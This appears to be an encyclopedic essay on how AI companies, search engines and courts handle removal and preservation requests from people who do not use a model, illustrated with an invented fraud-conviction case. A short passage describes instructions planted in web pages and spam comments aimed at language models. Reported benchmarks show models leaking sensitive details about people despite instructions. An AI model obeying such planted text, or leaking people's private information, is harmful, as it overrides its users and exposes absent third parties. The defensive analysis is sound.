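# Conflicting removal and preservation requests from people who do not use an AI model

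## What do people who do not use a model ask of it, and how do their requests conflict?

In artificial intelligence, a removal request is a request that a model stop containing, using or producing something, such as a person's old conviction, a painter's style or a dead actor's face. A preservation request is a request that a model, dataset or record keep something or remain able to produce it. Many of these requests come from third parties, meaning people and organisations that are affected by a model but did not build it and do not use it or run a business on it. Some requests are based on a legal right, such as the right to be forgotten, which lets people in the European Union ask for certain personal information to be erased. Others are based on copyright, and a few only on an appeal to a company's decency.

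The requests conflict because everyone shares the same model. When a company changes a chatbot's answers about one person, it changes them for every user who asks about that person, and sometimes it also changes the answers about other people with the same name.

### Four places a request can aim at

Chatbots and image generators learn from text and pictures, called training data. OpenAI says in *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* that its training data comes from the publicly accessible internet, from partners, and from users, hired trainers and researchers. The company acknowledges in its *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that this data may include copyrighted works and personal information.

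People can be in training data without having published anything. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) audited CommonPool, a public collection of 12.8 billion captioned images from the web. They found credit card and passport numbers, and they estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés. They also estimate that the face-blurring tool that comes with CommonPool misses at least 100 million real faces. CommonPool's makers distribute a table of web addresses, and users download the images themselves, so responsibility is easy to pass to someone else. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an older collection of the same type, and wanted them removed, one of its makers replied that the website hosting the images was responsible.

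Training uses the data to set the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. The model predicts the next word of a sentence, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to improve the prediction, and this repeats across an enormous quantity of text. Researchers have repeatedly got models to reproduce training passages word for word, so information from the text can remain in the model after training. OpenAI says that the finished model keeps no copies of the text, which is right in the sense that nobody can open a model and find a file on a particular person.

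*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) measured how many facts about named people a model retains. The study took 200 people with entries in Wikidata, a public database, half of them well known and half less so. For each person, it tested whether a model rated the true answer as more likely than 100 false ones for five ordinary facts, such as occupation and place of birth. The score subtracts what the model would predict about anyone and about someone with a similar-looking name. When a fact counted only if the model got it right under every phrasing, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B retained on average 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the lesser-known. When one successful phrasing was enough, the figure for the well-known group rose above 80%. Even the lesser-known people had a Wikidata entry, so the study offers little evidence about people with almost no presence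 online.

A model's weights can also produce claims that nobody ever wrote, which leaves no source document to delete. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, looked himself up on ChatGPT and read that he had murdered two of his children, had tried to murder a third and was serving 21 years in prison. The digital rights group noyb, which filed a complaint for him, reports in *AI hallucinations* (2025) that the story was false but gave the correct number and sex of his children and correctly named his home town.

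Many chatbots also fetch web pages when a user asks a question, which engineers call retrieval. OpenAI later had ChatGPT search the web when users ask who somebody is, and the murder story disappeared from its answers about Holmen. OpenAI replied that the case concerned a previous version, according to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*. noyb worries that the false story may still be in the model, even if ChatGPT now gives a correct answer from the web. The worry is reasonable, though noyb could not check. Retrieval can get a correction to users faster than a change to the training data, because the chatbot's next search can pick up a website's corrected page. *Right to be Forgotten in the Era of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Finckenberg-Broman and colleagues, 2023) points out that deleting the same page from the training data has no effect until the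 developer trains again.

The remaining place is the filter, a check outside the model that blocks questions before they reach it or answers before they reach the user. Cuthbertson reported in *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (December 2024) that ChatGPT ended any chat in which it had to write "David Mayer". Users tried asking it to read "reyam divad" from right to left, but 404 Media's *Not just David Mayer* records that this failed too, which suggests that the check covered answers and not only questions. A filter leaves the model's weights unchanged, and it must itself contain information about what it hides. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) observe in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a filter against pictures of Spiderman must have learned what Spiderman looks like. Similarly, a company that blocks a name has to keep that name on a list.

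Success at one of these places does not guarantee success at the others. Bogen and colleagues give the example of CommonCanvas, an image model whose developers trained it without copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse. He still appeared in some personal photographs in the training data, and the model can draw him. Conversely, a filter can hide a fact in one product while another company runs the same weights without the filter. *Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers adapt, combine and pass on one another's models, which can spread personal information from one model to an unknown number of models derived from it. The person concerned usually does not know that these models exist.

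### What people ask for

"Take me out of it" can therefore mean several things, and people who write to an AI company often do not say which they mean. The table lists six kinds of request.

| Request | What the person wants | Where the company would have to act | Who typically asks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exclude | Future models that learn nothing from the material | Training data | Artists, publishers |
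| Erase | An existing model without the influence of the material | Weights | Data subjects (the people whom information is about) |
| Suppress | No more answers or images that show it | Filter, sometimes weights | Data subjects, public figures, heirs |
| Correct | A true statement in place of a false one | Weights or retrieval | Anyone whom a model describes wrongly |
| Attribute | A name or a link next to the material | Mostly retrieval | Publishers, artists |
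| Keep | Continued access to the material | Any of the four | Victims, newspapers, archives |

Erasure is the hardest of these requests to carry out. Researchers in machine unlearning try to make a trained model behave as if it had never learned from certain data. OpenAI offers the public something closer to suppression. According to its *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT*, anyone, with or without an account, can ask the company to stop personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses if it is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or out of date. This does not remove the information from websites or search engines. A company brochure, *Privacy Designed With Intelligence*, likewise describes removing personal data "from model outputs".

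People who want an error corrected often find that the company suppresses the information instead. The American activist Robby Starbuck asked Meta to retract false claims its AI had made about him, find the cause and tell users what it would do. According to Fortune, he alleges in his lawsuit that Meta left the claims up for months, then "fixed" the problem by removing his name from the AI's written answers. In 2024, noyb asked OpenAI to rectify or erase a public figure's wrong date of birth. OpenAI replied that it could block the date on certain prompts but could not correct it. Suppression may be little better than the error for people who need to be findable to earn a living.

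A newspaper may want its articles excluded from training but still want readers to reach them through a chatbot's links. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) explains that OpenAI runs separate crawlers (programs that collect web pages) for these purposes. GPTBot gathers pages for training, while OAI-SearchBot finds pages for ChatGPT to link to. A publisher can therefore block GPTBot and allow OAI-SearchBot. Only whoever controls the website can make that choice, so it doesn't help the people the articles are about.

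People in the same position can want opposite things. In October 2025 relatives of the late actor Robin Williams and the late comedian George Carlin urged OpenAI to restrict videos of the two men on Sora, its video generator. Zelda Williams posted, "Please, just stop sending me AI videos of Dad," according to Axios' *OpenAI's Sora deepfakes of Robin Williams, George Carlin spark outrage* (2025). Two months earlier the journalist Jim Acosta had interviewed an AI avatar of Joaquin Oliver, who died at 17 in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. Axios' *Deepfaked after death* (2025) reports that Oliver's father is the executor of his son's estate and so controls the use of his name and image. Other people now forbid any such likeness in their wills. A single rule that either banned or allowed re-creations of the dead would override the wishes of some of these families.

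### How the requests collide

Because Williams and Oliver are different people, a company could in principle satisfy both families. In five kinds of conflict, though, satisfying both sides is impossible or much harder.

One person may want a fact removed while another wants it kept. Mario Costeja González searched for his name on Google, found a newspaper notice about himself and asked both the newspaper and Google to remove his name. Both refused, as Zhang and colleagues recount, and the lawsuit that followed established the right to be forgotten in Europe. The same conflict now arises with chatbots. OpenAI says that for criminal convictions it considers how much time has passed and whether the public still has an interest in the information.

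A photograph can have two people with a claim to it. Hong and colleagues distinguish the data subject, whose face is in the picture, from the data owner, usually the photographer, who is likely to hold the copyright. The uploader may be someone else, such as a photography company that posts a portrait as advertising without the sitter's knowledge. The sitter may want the portrait removed from a training set while the photographer wants it kept, with a credit. Blurring the face, which is CommonPool's default, would partly satisfy the sitter, but the photographer would be credited for a portrait whose subject can't be seen clearly.

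Some requests come from people whom a system has confused with someone of a similar name. Jeffery Battle, a US Air Force veteran who runs an aerospace business, sued Microsoft in July 2023. According to the law firm BCLP's summary of his complaint, he alleges that the search engine Bing merged him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, a convicted terrorist. The other man belonged to a group that tried to join the Taliban after the attacks of September 11, according to Knowing Machines' *Battle v. Microsoft*, and the veteran wants the false information removed from Bing's results. But the conviction is real, and deleting it would remove a matter of public record. Blocking the veteran's name would remove his business from the answers along with the false information. A filter that distinguished the men by first name would depend on the order of two letters, "Jeffery" versus "Jeffrey".

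Heirs can disagree among themselves. *The right to stay dead*, a Canadian opinion piece in National Magazine, considers a widow who has an AI version of her husband made for herself, against the wishes of another relative. Canadian law would give the relative little help. The privacy statute does not cover what people do for personal or domestic purposes. Copyright in the husband's letters or recordings would let its holder contest the use of those materials but not the re-creation itself, and the holder is often the widow. Four Canadian jurisdictions have laws on the digital assets of the dead, but these cover giving the executor accounts and photographs, not what anyone may build from them.

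Finally, a requester can be at odds with users who want an answer. In 2024, certain names caused ChatGPT to fail, including those of two law professors, Jonathan Zittrain and Jonathan Turley. A student who typed either name mid-conversation got an error message and lost the chat. Some users suspected censorship. Another blocked name was David Mayer, and 404 Media could not establish which David Mayer the block concerned or why it existed. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how companies respond to removal requests, but better evidence of how a blocked name disrupts everyone else's use of the model, whatever the reason for the block.

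### The case of Mara Lind

Real disputes often combine several of these conflicts, as in the following case, which is invented.

In 2009 a court convicted Mara Lind of fraud. Lind now asks a chatbot company to stop its model from mentioning the conviction. A victim of the fraud and a local newspaper ask the company to keep the information available. A dentist also named Mara Lind asks the company not to block the name.

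## What does a model owe to people who are not its users?

When a stranger asks a chatbot about Mara Lind, Lind, the victim, the newspaper and the dentist can't instruct the model or object to its answer, and they will probably never see it. AI companies publish documents on how their models should behave. Most of this guidance concerns the people who give the models instructions, but some of it covers everyone else.

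### Instructions and interests

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its model Claude to behave, and Anthropic uses the text in training. It reserves "principal" for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and users. Claude should also give weight to some other people's interests, but it does not have to follow their instructions. Lind could become a principal by opening a chat and telling Claude not to mention the conviction, but the instruction would apply only to that chat, and the next person to ask about Lind would also be a principal.

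Anthropic's category of non-principals includes the other party when Claude translates for someone, AI agents working for somebody else, documents, search results and the output of software tools. If a user shares an email that contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information about the email and keep following the user's instructions. Claude should still treat human non-principals decently. In a negotiation, for example, it should be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing that side's interests.

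The negotiation example concerns people who are in the conversation, while Lind is only its topic. Lind's protection has to come from Anthropic's more general wish that Claude put being "broadly ethical", which includes avoiding harmful actions, above being helpful to operators and users. But Askell and colleagues describe this priority as an overall weighing, not a strict ranking, so it does not settle what Claude should do about a 17-year-old conviction.

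OpenAI draws a similar line in a more legalistic way. Its *Model Spec* (2025) assigns every instruction a level of authority. Root rules, which nobody can override in a conversation, come first, followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, developers' instructions, users' instructions and default guidelines. Quoted text, attached files and web pages have no authority unless someone higher up grants it. In one example, a spam filter should mark a comment promoting a cryptocurrency as spam, even though the comment includes a note assuring language models that it is definitely not spam.

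Two of the root rules protect outsiders directly. The one-sentence rule on creators requires the model to respect creators, their work and their intellectual property rights while trying to be helpful to users. Most of the detail is in its examples. The model should refuse to give the full lyrics of a song still in copyright but can offer an analysis of its themes, and it should not help a user get past a newspaper's paywall. In another example, a developer tells a library assistant that it may output any book at full length. The model should still refuse and offer a summary, because a developer cannot waive a root rule.

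Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a model must refuse requests for people's private or sensitive details, even if they are already on the web. What counts as private depends partly on context, and for public figures the model should provide information that is generally public and unlikely to cause harm. A user in Toronto can therefore get the mayor's office number but not the mayor's personal mobile number. Excessive caution also violates the Spec, for example when a model refuses to give the office number or the contact details of estate agents who advertise for business.

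Neither rule gives outsiders a way to make requests, which OpenAI takes through a separate procedure with its own criteria. It is also not obvious how the privacy rule applies to Lind, who is not a public figure but whose conviction a court announced and a newspaper reported. OpenAI's examples are mostly contact details and identity numbers, which are easier cases.

When a law requires a model to leave out more than the Spec does, OpenAI wants the model to tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. This protects users from silent censorship, but it could undo the removal. A user who is told that the model has left out a criminal record for legal reasons knows most of what Lind wanted to hide.

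OpenAI has revised the Spec several times since. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe updates in December 2025 and August 2026, largely about teenagers, and list no change to either rule. A larger revision followed on October 29, 2026, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a reorganisation around five values. One is care, which includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

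Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority basically unchanged. OpenAI now puts more emphasis on private personal information when it explains what root rules are for, which is good for non-users. But it moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level. Under the 2025 version of this rule, models were to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to users and non-users. Users can explicitly override user-level rules, so on paper non-users have lost some protection. Mowshowitz cites an assessment by Anthropic's model Opus that the change makes no practical difference, given what users could already do.

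### A page that asks not to be summarised

Suppose a web page contains the line "do not summarise this author", and a user asks a chatbot to summarise the essay on that page.

The line is not a command under either company's rules, because it arrived in the text of a page the model opened while handling the user's request. In a similar example from OpenAI, a page contains a request for "language models visiting this site" to add a certain link to their answers, and the model should leave the link out. The line would have some authority if the user had told the model to respect any wishes stated on the page.

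The line is still evidence that somebody objects to summaries, though it is hard to tell who. An author would more naturally write "me" or "my work". It might come from a publisher losing readers to chatbots, or from an enemy who wants the author forgotten. The reason is also unclear. Earlier summaries may have misrepresented the essay, or the essay may be too personal to spread further.

When an essay's web page has a request not to summarise it, the model has to consider which interests the request might protect. If the concern is copying, a short summary in fresh words is probably fine, since OpenAI proposes a summary as the alternative to reproducing a book. The model could also link to the page and mention the request, so the user can decide whether to read the original. If the essay gives a former partner's home address, the model should leave it out whether or not the page has such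 a request.

The rule against obeying instructions in web pages leaves an author no way to be heard inside the conversation, which may seem harsh when the author has a good reason for objecting. Without the rule, Lind could publish a page instructing models never to mention the conviction, the newspaper could publish one instructing them always to mention it, and a model's answer would depend on which page the search found. People who could afford to put up many pages would have the most influence.

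### Why would outsiders have a claim at all?

Companies wrote these rules and could withdraw them. Whether outsiders would then have a legitimate complaint is a moral question, which people have approached in several ways.

Batya Friedman and David Hendry, in *Value Sensitive Design* (2019), call people who are affected by a technology without using it indirect stakeholders. Doctors and nurses use a hospital's record system, for example, but patients also have much at stake, even though they may never use it. Friedman and Hendry want designers to identify such people early and find out what matters to them. In an earlier study, Friedman and other researchers showed live video of a public plaza in an office, and asked both the people in the office and the people walking across the plaza what they thought of it. A chatbot company could similarly consult people with old convictions and victims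 of crime before deciding how its model should answer questions about named individuals.

The philosopher Noëmi Manders-Huits objected in *What Values in Design?* (2011) that the method collects people's values without an ethical theory to say which of them should count. This is a serious problem. A better lock affects burglars, who would no doubt object to it, but nobody owes them a worse one. Defenders can reply that designers may combine the method with any ethical theory they find convincing, and that even without one, it makes them think about people who never take part in user testing. That seems right, but it means the reason Lind has a claim must come from outside the method.

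One possible answer is the all-affected principle from democratic theory, which holds that everyone whose interests a decision affects should have a say in it. Robert Goodin examined it in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007). A group cannot vote on who belongs to it until it has members, which is known as the boundary problem. Part of the principle's appeal is that it addresses this problem by giving membership to the people affected. But who is affected depends on what the group decides, and that depends on who is in the group. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which would give nearly everyone a say in nearly every decision.

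A chatbot shows the difficulty clearly because it can make a claim about anyone on Earth. If eight billion people have an equal say in its policy on old convictions, Lind has almost no influence. Goodin accepts that the principle extends this far and sees that as a reason to give the vote to far more people or, failing that, to limit what insiders may do to outsiders. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey's *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010) more usefully proposes that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stake in it. Lind and the victim would then count for much more than a user who is merely curious, though neither would be guaranteed the outcome they want.

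T. M. Scanlon starts from what people can justify to one another. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argues that an act is wrong if it would be forbidden by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject. Anyone can object to a principle, customer or not, and the strength of the objection depends on how heavily the principle burdens that person compared with how heavily the alternatives burden others. The burglar's complaint fails this test because householders would have a much stronger complaint against a rule that kept their locks weak.

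Lind could reasonably reject a principle that lets a model repeat anything ever published about anyone, because it would bring the conviction to the attention of every landlord and employer for life, and a narrower rule would give users most of the same benefit. The victim, or somebody about to entrust their savings to Lind, could reasonably reject a principle that makes a model withhold whatever the person concerned dislikes. The test rules out both extremes, but choosing among the rules in between requires some way of weighing the claims.

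Scanlon compares complaints one person at a time and doesn't add them up, which is a worry when many people are affected. He imagines a technician trapped in a television station's transmitter room, suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing the technician would mean interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match, and Scanlon says the rescuers should do it no matter how many people are watching. Most readers agree with him about this case. But popular chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, each of whom loses very little when one fact disappears. If small losses never add up, anyone with a serious complaint prevails over all of these users, and repeated removals could shrink the public record.

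Scanlon's defenders can answer that some of the losses are large. Someone whom Lind defrauds next year because they had no warning has a complaint at least as strong as Lind's. Scanlon judges principles from the standpoint of anyone who might have to live under them, so that future victim already counts. I think this answer works for fraud, where one person can lose a great deal, but less well for something like an accurate history of a town, where each reader loses only a little.

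In *Privacy in Context* (2010), Helen Nissenbaum sets out a theory of privacy called contextual integrity. She argues that information carries norms from the setting in which people shared it, and that a new flow of that information violates privacy when it breaks those norms. Describing a flow requires five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and on what terms it passes, such as in confidence or by legal duty. In 2009 a court announced Lind's conviction and a local newspaper reported it. If a chatbot brings it up today when a neighbour asks for gardening contacts, the fact and the person are the same, but the sender, the recipient and the terms have all changed. On this view, repeating information can violate privacy even if it was already public. OpenAI's privacy rule follows similar reasoning, since it applies to information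 that is already online.

Critics find the theory conservative. If existing norms decide which flows of information are acceptable, a new technology will look like a violation simply because it is new, and bad old norms will be protected. Nissenbaum replies that existing norms have only a presumption in their favour, which a new practice can overcome by better serving people's interests and the purposes of the setting. This reply is good in principle, but people disagree about what the setting is when they use a chatbot. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a library will expect it to produce the old newspaper report on request, while someone who thinks of it as a talkative acquaintance will expect it to be tactful about the report.

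### Do models protect people who are absent?

*PrivacyLens* (Shao et al., 2024) turns contextual integrity into a test for AI models. It collects 493 privacy norms and expands each into a short story, then into a simulated task for an AI agent with access to material such as emails and notes. In many cases the sensitive information was about someone other than the user. Models did better when asked whether sharing the information would be acceptable than when they had to carry out the task. Even when instructed to protect privacy, GPT-4 leaked sensitive information in about 26% of cases and Llama 3 70B in about 39%. A model's ability to state a norm is therefore poor evidence that it will follow the norm when carrying out a task.

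Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025) tested assistants with long memories in *CIMemories*. They invented users with more than 100 personal attributes each and gave the models tasks for which some attributes were necessary and others inappropriate to reveal. The worst model inappropriately revealed up to 69% of attributes. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-5 was 0.1% on a single task, but it rose to 9.6% over 40 tasks and to 25.1% when the researchers ran the same prompts five times. The people exposed were the assistant's own users, but the way leaks accumulate is also a concern for someone like Lind, because any number of strangers can ask about the same person, and one careless answer may be enough to expose them.

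In *MAGPIE* (2025), Juneja and colleagues made it harder for agents to keep secrets by giving several of them a shared problem that they could not solve without using private information. Across 200 tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 leaked up to 35.1% of the sensitive information and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro up to 50.7%, although the researchers had explicitly told them not to reveal it. Both companies now have newer models, so these figures may not describe current ones. All three tests use invented people, which avoids exposing real people's information but leaves open how often such leaks happen in ordinary use.

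### Who should answer?

If Lind has a claim, it could be against the model, which produces the answer, or against the company that runs it. The model is badly placed to judge the claim because in a conversation it has only the user's account and any search results. It cannot check that a message comes from Lind, ask the victim for a reply or make its decision binding on the next conversation. A company can do all three, and it can also pay compensation. OpenAI also would not want its models to take up Lind's cause, since it forbids them to enforce law or morality on their own initiative.

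There is also a case for letting the model use its own judgement. Who is asking and why often becomes clear only in the conversation, and those facts matter under contextual integrity. A user who is about to invest money with Lind has a better reason to learn of the fraud than one who wants to embarrass a neighbour. A company that makes a single decision for everyone has to ignore that difference. Anthropic plainly expects some moral judgement from the model, since Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse even when Anthropic itself asks for something unethical.

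But Claude can exercise judgement without being accountable for the result. An employee at a records office is supposed to be discreet, and if they aren't, the person harmed complains to the office. Similarly, the company should hear outsiders' requests, decide them and explain its decisions, and the model should apply those decisions with attention to context. If the model then reveals Lind's home address, Lind should be able to hold the company responsible without showing which part of the model went wrong.

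Responsibility to non-users is more complicated when a business builds on a model. Anthropic says that operators who accept its usage policies take on responsibility for appropriate use on their own platforms. If a tenant-screening firm built its product on Claude and instructed it to list every conviction it could find, Lind would have a complaint against the firm, which chose to ask for convictions. But a rejected tenant may never learn that a model was involved, let alone which firm or developer supplied it. Lind can complain to the right company only if the landlord has to name the screening firm and the firm has to name the model.

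## How do search engines weigh removal against public access?

Search engines have been deciding requests like Lind's since 2014. In the European Union (EU), people can ask a search engine to delist a page, which means dropping it from the results for their name while the page stays online. Courts and regulators have since been working out when the search engine should agree.

### An auction notice from 1998

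In January and March 1998, the Spanish newspaper La Vanguardia published notices that named Mario Costeja González in connection with a property auction to recover social security debts. In 2010, when a Google search for his name still returned both pages, he complained to Spain's data protection agency. He asked it to make the newspaper remove, alter or shield the pages and to make Google remove the links. He said the debt proceedings had ended years earlier and were now irrelevant.

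The agency rejected the complaint against La Vanguardia because the newspaper had a legal justification for printing the notices. A government ministry had ordered their publication to attract as many bidders as possible. The agency upheld the complaint against Google, which was under no such order. Google challenged the decision in court, and the Spanish judges referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU).

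In *Google Spain SL v Agencia Española de Protección de Datos* (2014), the CJEU held that a search engine is responsible for how it handles personal data, even when other people wrote the pages. The judges were most concerned about searches by name, which collect scattered pages into an overview of one person that would otherwise be very hard to assemble. Anyone can use that overview to build a profile of the person. Listing a page under someone's name can therefore intrude on their privacy more than publishing the page did.

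The Court then held that a person's privacy and data protection rights override, as a rule, both the search engine's commercial interest and the public's interest in finding the information by searching for the person's name. The public's interest prevails if there is a particular reason, such as the person's role in public life. The right to have links removed can cover true, lawfully published information, and the person does not have to show that the link causes harm. Sixteen years after the auction, the Court saw no particular reason to keep the links, but it left the Spanish court to verify this.

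Greece and Austria had argued that Costeja González should take the matter up with the publisher. The Court thought this would protect people too little, because other sites can easily copy a page, some publishers are not subject to EU law, and journalists have exemptions that apparently do not apply to search engines. La Vanguardia could therefore keep its pages online, but Google had to stop listing them in results for searches of his name.

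### The right to erasure and its exceptions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, puts the right to be forgotten in Article 17. A person can demand erasure on any of six grounds:

- The organisation no longer needs the data for the purpose it had.
- The person withdraws consent, and the organisation has no other legal basis.
- The person objects to the use, and the objection succeeds.
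- The organisation used the data unlawfully.
- Another law requires erasure.
- An online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent.

Article 17(3) gives five exceptions, which protect people and bodies that need to keep information. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's national privacy regulators, concluded in its *Guidelines 5/2019 on the criteria of the Right to be Forgotten* (2020) that most of these exceptions are poorly suited to delisting search results.

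| Exception | Example of what it protects | Can a search engine rely on it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Freedom of expression and information | A newspaper's report of a trial | Yes, and this is the usual ground for refusing |
| Legal obligation or public task | Entries that a company register must publish | Rarely, because the duty falls on the register |
| Public health | A health agency's records of an outbreak | Rarely, because health work seldom needs a search by name |
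| Archiving, research and statistics | Court files in a national archive | Only if the search engine itself pursues the research |
| Legal claims | Documents that a company needs for a lawsuit | Rarely, because delisting leaves the documents intact |

A delisted page stays online and still appears under other search terms, so delisting seldom stops an archive or a health agency from doing its work. The search engine should weigh a historian's interest in finding the page by name as part of the public's interest in access. Similarly, a legal duty to publish information on a register is evidence that the public should be able to see it, but does not settle whether it should appear whenever someone searches for the person's name.

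The industry body DIGITALEUROPE (2020) objected to what it called a blanket assertion in the draft guidelines that the exceptions do not suit delisting, and pointed out that freedom of expression is one of them. The complaint was fair. The final guidelines refer to "most" of the exceptions and accept that a search engine may refuse to delist a link when it is strictly necessary for users' freedom of information.

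Under the directive that preceded the GDPR, people who objected to the use of their data needed "compelling legitimate grounds". Under the GDPR, they only have to point to their particular situation, such as a search result that hurts them when they apply for jobs, and the search engine has to show compelling grounds for keeping the link. The EDPB's *Search engine delisting* (2026), a factsheet for search companies, repeats that the presumption favours the individual. If the arguments about Lind's conviction were evenly balanced, the search engine would therefore have to remove the link.

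### What counts for and against delisting

The regulators first published criteria in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on the implementation of the Court of Justice* (2014). They stressed that no criterion is decisive by itself and that the list would grow with experience. The EDPB later replaced the Working Party, and its guidelines keep the main criteria. A request is stronger if the person has no role in public life, or if the information concerns their private life rather than their work. It is also stronger if a court has found the page libellous, if the page presents something false as fact, or if it concerns a fairly minor offence from long ago that still harms the person.

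Some cases are easy to decide. In one example from the EDPB's factsheet, a company directory still lists an employee ten years after they left, and the search engine should delist the page. The search engine may refuse a senior official's request to delist an article about a recent corruption scandal in their own office. An adult who regrets an embarrassing forum post they wrote at 14 should normally be able to get it delisted, because the GDPR gives children special protection.

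Google's *European privacy requests Search removals FAQs* describes the company's procedure. Google first checks that the request is complete, that the person has a connection to a European country, and that the person's name appears on the page and brings the page up in a search. If so, it weighs the information against the public interest. For crimes, Google leans towards delisting if the person was acquitted or the conviction is spent, meaning that local law no longer holds it against the offender. It also considers how old the material is and what kind of crime it describes.

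Google's public record of these requests, *Requests to delist content under European privacy law*, includes anonymised decisions. Google delisted a 2003 news article about a Croatian family's living conditions. It also delisted 12 pages about an Austrian who had faced legal proceedings, later dropped, over banned nationalist lyrics on a fraternity's invitation. The person had been a student and was not politically active. But Google refused to delist four articles about a Belgian who received a seven-year sentence in 2006 for raping and abusing a relative and two other minors. It also refused a Bulgarian politician's request to delist 11 pages, although some discussed the politician's sexual orientation. The politician had already disclosed this in a book, and Google cited the politician's current public role as its reason.

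Lind's case falls between these. Seventeen years have passed and Lind is a private individual, which favours delisting. But fraud is not obviously a minor offence, and it is some evidence of how a person handles other people's money. Google would probably delist the newspaper's report if Lind now works as a gardener, but would probably keep the link if Lind sells investments, because the conviction would bear on that work.

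Neither decision would harm the dentist. Google delists individual pages, so if it removed those about the fraud conviction, the dentist's website would still appear in a search for "Mara Lind", and patients would no longer see the conviction next to it.

### Sensitive facts, borders and disputed truth

The CJEU has refined the test in several later cases. *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), named after France's data regulator, concerned sensitive information such as religious beliefs and criminal proceedings. According to *Forget me not*, a blog post from the law firm Kemp Little, the complainants were public figures unhappy with news coverage of criminal and religious allegations about them. The GDPR generally forbids organisations to handle sensitive information without special justification. A literal reading of that rule would have made much of an ordinary search index illegal.

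The Court avoided this result by having the search engine make the assessment when someone asks. The search engine must then decide whether listing the page under the person's name is strictly necessary to protect users' freedom of information, given how seriously the listing intrudes on the person's privacy. The Court also ruled that if a link to an old report of a criminal case stays, the search engine must arrange the results so that users see the current legal position first. If the person was later acquitted, the acquittal would appear at the top of the list, which may help them more than results that don't mention the case.

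On the same day, the CJEU held in *Google v CNIL* (2019) that EU law does not require worldwide delisting. The regulators had insisted in 2014 that delisting should cover google.com as well as Google's national sites. According to Search Engine Land, the French regulator told Google in 2015 to delist pages worldwide, and Google appealed. Under the ruling, search engines must delist pages across the EU and take steps to stop or seriously discourage people there from getting around the delisting. A national authority can still order worldwide delisting after weighing the interests in a particular case.

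Google now removes the links from all its European sites and uses location data to hide them from anyone searching in the requester's own country. A landlord in Canada could still find the conviction by searching Lind's name. This is unsatisfying for Lind, but removing the links worldwide would let European regulators decide what Canadians can find, and Canada may weigh privacy against free expression differently. Kemp Little notes that the balance can differ even between EU countries.

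*TU and RE v Google* (2022) concerned information that the people requesting removal said was false. Two managers of an investment group asked Google to delist articles criticising the group's investment model, along with thumbnail photographs of themselves. Dawn's *Google must remove 'manifestly inaccurate' data, EU top court says* reports that Google refused because it did not know whether the articles were accurate. A German court asked the CJEU what Google should have done.

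The Court put the burden of proof on the managers. The CJEU's press release on the case, *Right to erasure ('right to be forgotten')* (2022), explains that a search engine must delist information if the person proves that it is manifestly inaccurate, and that the person does not first need to win a case against the publisher. *ECJ rules that Google must remove data*, from the law directory Chambers, adds that the person need only provide evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, and that the search engine does not have to look for facts itself.

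This rule is compatible with the presumption in the individual's favour because the two concern different matters. A search engine can be expected to explain why the public needs a link, but it usually has no way of knowing whether an article is true. Without the rule, anyone could remove accurate criticism just by calling it false. The rule works well when the truth is easy to show. For example, a man whom a website falsely accuses of murdering his children can show that they are alive. It is much harder to prove that critics of an investment model are wrong, because much of their criticism may be opinion.

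### When the archive itself has to change

These rulings all left the original page unchanged. The European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg, which is separate from the EU, went further in a case about the Belgian newspaper Le Soir. In 1994 the paper reported on a car accident that killed two people and injured three, and printed the driver's full name (Tomlinson, 2023, *Case Law, Strasbourg*). The driver, whom the court calls G., served his sentence and obtained legal rehabilitation, but anyone who searched for his name could easily find the article in Le Soir's online archive. Belgian courts ordered the publisher, Patrick Hurbain, to anonymise the online version, and he complained that this violated his freedom of expression.

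In the European Court of Human Rights' *Hurbain v. Belgium* (2023), its Grand Chamber ruled against him by 12 votes to 5. It set out seven criteria for such cases:

- the nature of the archived information
- the time since the events and since publication
- whether the information is still of interest
- whether the person is well known, and how they have behaved since
- the harm that continued availability causes them
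- how accessible the archive is
- the effect of the measure on freedom of expression, especially that of the press

G. was not a public figure, the article was twenty years old when the publisher had to anonymise it, and the judges accepted that his name had no topical, historical or scientific interest. The freely available article in effect gave him what the European Court of Human Rights called a "virtual criminal record". The judges also found that replacing a name would not burden the publisher excessively. The order did not apply to the printed newspaper of 1994.

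Judge Carlo Ranzoni and four colleagues dissented and would have found for the newspaper. There is a good argument for their position. Delisting would have removed the article from searches for G.'s name, which were his main problem, and left the article as Le Soir published it. If G. later stood for parliament, a search engine could quickly restore the link, whereas a journalist reading an anonymised archive could no longer tell that the driver was the candidate. A newspaper that receives many such demands may also find it cheaper to remove names than to defend keeping them.

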